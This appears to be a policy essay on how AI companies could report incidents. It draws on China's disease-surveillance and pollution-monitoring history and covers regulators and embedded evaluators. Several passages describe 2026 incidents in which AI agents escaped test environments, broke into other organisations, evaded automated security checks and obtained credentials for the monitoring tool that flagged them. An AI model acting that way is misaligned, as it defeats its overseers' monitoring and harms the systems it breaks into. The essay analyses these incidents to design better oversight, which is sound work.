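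Regulators could improve reporting by requiring periodic searches of test records, so that ignorance is no longer a defence, and by reducing penalties for companies that report promptly, as China's cybersecurity rules already do. A cash reward like the one China introduced for the first person to report an outbreak would not motivate a company of this size, though it might motivate one of the engineers.

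### Overload and the case for filtering

The case for sending everything to a central authority is weak. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six bad ones, or one in 23,501. If it had sent every record to a regulator and an official had spent ten minutes on each, reading them all would have taken one person nearly twelve years of working time. Anthropic finished its search in about two days, so it must have used software.

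In 2013 a few dozen pneumonia reports a day were enough to strain China's laboratories, and local staff quickly dismissed most automated alerts. Something similar may have happened at OpenAI in June, though the company has not described its staff's workload that way.

Filtering also improves accuracy. The Record pointed out that the first accounts by Hugging Face and OpenAI described materially different routes into Hugging Face's systems. A government that acted on only one account might have warned other companies about the wrong weakness. Similarly, the alarming report from Wuhan Central Hospital contained a mistake, a false positive for SARS. Some details also need to stay private for a while. If OpenAI had published the software flaws its models found before the software's maker could fix them, criminals could have used those flaws.

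The key is when reports are filtered. In China, the local CDC checked a measles case only after Beijing had the record, but it checked an outbreak report before sending it on. An AI channel could follow the measles model by letting any engineer on duty send a notice within hours, with a few lines saying that a model had accessed something it should not have and that nobody yet knew why. The company would then investigate and could withdraw the notice if the alarm was false. The authority would have to promise not to treat a withdrawn notice as an offence, or companies would go back to checking first.

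### A receiver without the power to act

The AI Office has more authority over companies than China CDC had over hospitals, and it has already used some of its enforcement powers. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information after judging the documents they had handed over voluntarily to be insufficient.

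Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer who sits on the Irish AI Advisory Council, thinks these powers are still too weak. He told MLex that the office can demand information, evaluate models and ask for safety measures, but cannot keep a model off the European market, and that its strongest power is to impose a fine. This somewhat understates the law, since Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the Commission can fine a provider that refuses. But these powers are of little use against a prototype in an American laboratory that nobody in Europe can buy.

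Speed is also a limit. On 6 December, more than four months after the disclosures, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, and a decision on formal proceedings might slip to January. An agent that breaks into a company in four days will finish long before such proceedings begin.

The companies could act much faster. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious records, and OpenAI shut down and encrypted the prototype. In Wuhan, a doctor who recognised the new disease could not close the market or warn the public, so a warning was useful only if it reached someone who could. An AI developer can usually stop the immediate danger itself, so an outside authority's more important task is to warn the developer's competitors and possible victims, and to check whether the developer has really stopped.

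### Automatic data feeds

Reformers in both fields hope to take the decision to report away from people with something to lose. China's air pollution monitoring offers good evidence on this. Until the 2010s, local officials collected and reported their own cities' readings, and their superiors judged them partly by the results. The central government then installed monitors that sent readings to Beijing automatically.

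*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (2022), by Michael Greenstone, Guojun He, Ruixue Jia and Tong Liu, compares reported levels of PM10, small particles that people can inhale, just before and just after each of 654 stations switched to automatic monitoring. The stations switched on different days. There is no reason for actual air quality to jump on the day a station switches, so any sudden change in the figures must come from a change in measurement or reporting.

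Reported PM10 immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher, so earlier reports had given only about 74% of the level the machines measured. New equipment might explain part of the jump, but the jump was larger in poorer cities and cities with dirtier air, which suggests that officials understated pollution more when they had worse news to report. Residents seem to have learned something from the new figures, since online searches for face masks and air filters increased.

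Cheating continued after monitoring was automated. In 2016, staff of a district environmental office in Xi'an blocked the air inlets of monitoring equipment with cotton gauze, and a court later convicted them of damaging a computer information system. In Linfen, a coal city in Shanxi province, officials had people interfere with six national monitoring stations about a hundred times in 2017 and 2018. Both schemes required physical access to the equipment and carried a risk of prison, which made them harder than writing down a lower number.

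For AI, the nearest equivalent would be an automatic notice whenever a test computer that should be sealed off connects to the outside world. In both companies' incidents, such a connection preceded the harm, and Anthropic believes monitoring its test records in real time would have revealed the problem sooner. Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, wants to go further by requiring companies to publish full records of what engineers asked their agents to do and what the agents did.

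The air monitors worked because Beijing knew in advance what to measure. A rule about unauthorised connections would work like the network's alert for a single case of plague. It would detect the next escape of the same kind, but not a danger that nobody had thought to define.

Unlike viruses, AI agents can also interfere with the monitoring. The METR and Redwood investigators found that agents evaded automated security checks at OpenAI and Hugging Face but made less effort to avoid people. Inside OpenAI, the agents obtained credentials for the tool that had raised the June alert. A feed to a regulator would therefore have to run on equipment that the agents, and ideally the company, could not alter.

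### Observers inside the companies

An alternative is to place outsiders where they can read the records themselves. This helped in the Anhui study, where surveillance officers checked admissions daily and found 335 patients whom the doctors had not reported. The expert teams that visited Wuhan in January 2020 show the risk of depending instead on what local officials say.

Most early evaluations of AI companies were more like visits. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes access to each company's most capable internal models, including the raw text of their reasoning. The assessment did not prevent the incidents that began in April, but it was not designed to monitor every test.

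In October, Anthropic moved towards the Anhui arrangement. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access like an employee's. The team's six members have company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, Boero (2026) notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require them to remove certain sensitive information. Anthropic argues that publishing everything would help malicious users and reveal commercial secrets, and that evaluators can instead see the evidence and share their conclusions.

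The first results show how much the redactions matter. In its report on the four companies and its later one on OpenAI's agents, METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. By contrast, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The report assessed how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research, which is commercially more sensitive than most accidents. Even so, readers had to trust METR's judgment on the central points.

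METR may at least disclose that material was redacted and whether its findings depended on it. Nobody in Wuhan had a comparable right to disclose, when the city's published total fell to 41, that officials had left out more than a hundred suspected cases. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes terms similar to METR's that OpenAI agreed to with four outside groups in November. OpenAI can redact confidential information and may ask for a delay in publication. A delay does little harm to a study of long-term risk but could make an incident warning too late to be useful.

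SE Gyges, a writer on AI, rejects the whole arrangement in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), arguing that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, which can revoke any authority it has granted. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but Gyges points out that those supervisors have state power behind them.

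The criticism of METR's authority is hard to answer. A local CDC also had qualified staff who depended on the government they were supposed to inform on. But Gyges goes too far in treating observers without legal power as worthless. The Anhui officers had no power over the hospitals but still found out what the hospitals were missing. Observers can discover incidents without formal authority, but they need it when a company wants them to leave or keep quiet.

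Amodei's pledge makes evaluators responsible for reporting incidents, but the passage Gyges quotes does not name a recipient. A law could let embedded evaluators send an immediate, unredacted notice to the regulator. The company could still remove secrets from the published version. There would then be separate rules for what the government may know and what competitors may know, which present agreements tend to treat together.

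### Where the comparison fails

Disease reporting in China depended on tens of thousands of institutions. By September 2026 the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies. A regulator can keep track of each of these companies and ask why one has reported nothing for a year, which officials in Beijing could not have done for every hospital. But with so few companies, a channel can fail because one stays silent, whereas a new disease would probably reach several hospitals.

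AI developers have much better records than doctors did. Most medical files in Anhui did not record contact with sick people or animals, and such details are hard to recover later. Computers can record every action an AI agent takes. Hugging Face used an AI model to read more than 17,000 logged events and reconstruct its break-in within hours. Anthropic could find incidents three months old. A later search of the records can therefore make up for a missed report, provided the company has kept them and nobody has altered them.

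AI companies will cite competition and security as reasons for secrecy, whereas Wuhan's officials could cite state secrets and public order. Commercial secrets can be legitimate, and companies would soon report less detail to a regulator that leaked them. But commercial secrets cover almost everything about how a company trains and tests its models, so a company can nearly always find a plausible reason to withhold a detail.

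The largest difference is that an AI developer is usually reporting a problem with its own product, found in a test it designed. It often holds most of the evidence and could also be blamed for the problem. A hospital that reported an unusual pneumonia was not admitting that it had caused the disease. In Wuhan, hospitals had the evidence, and the obstruction came mainly from officials who feared blame for an outbreak in their area. The local governments that measured their own air pollution are a closer match for AI companies, and they understated it by about a quarter.

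Victims partly make up for this. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, published its notice and called in law enforcement without waiting for OpenAI to admit responsibility. A reporting system could accept reports from anyone an AI agent has harmed, and pass on to AI regulators what victims tell the police. It could not rely on victims, though, since the two organisations that Anthropic reached did not know that anything had happened.

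### From one government to another

A channel that reports to a national authority does not by itself inform other countries. Early in the Wuhan outbreak, the World Health Organization learned of the cases from a local website, even though international rules require governments to notify it of serious outbreaks. There is no comparable organisation for AI incidents, and no treaty requires one government to tell another about them.

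OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, but in the 2026 incidents their agents could reach any computer connected to the internet. According to Stanciuc, the Commission was still asking in October whether the breaches had affected any organisation in the EU. It had to ask the companies because no other government had a duty to inform it. If the developers had reported only to California, the state could have kept the reports confidential, and the governments of the victims' countries might have heard nothing.

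The alert channel that the United States and China agreed to in September would connect only those two governments, and either could decide not to use it. In both 2026 cases, publication reached more people than any official message. Hugging Face's notice warned everyone who used its platform, and OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records.
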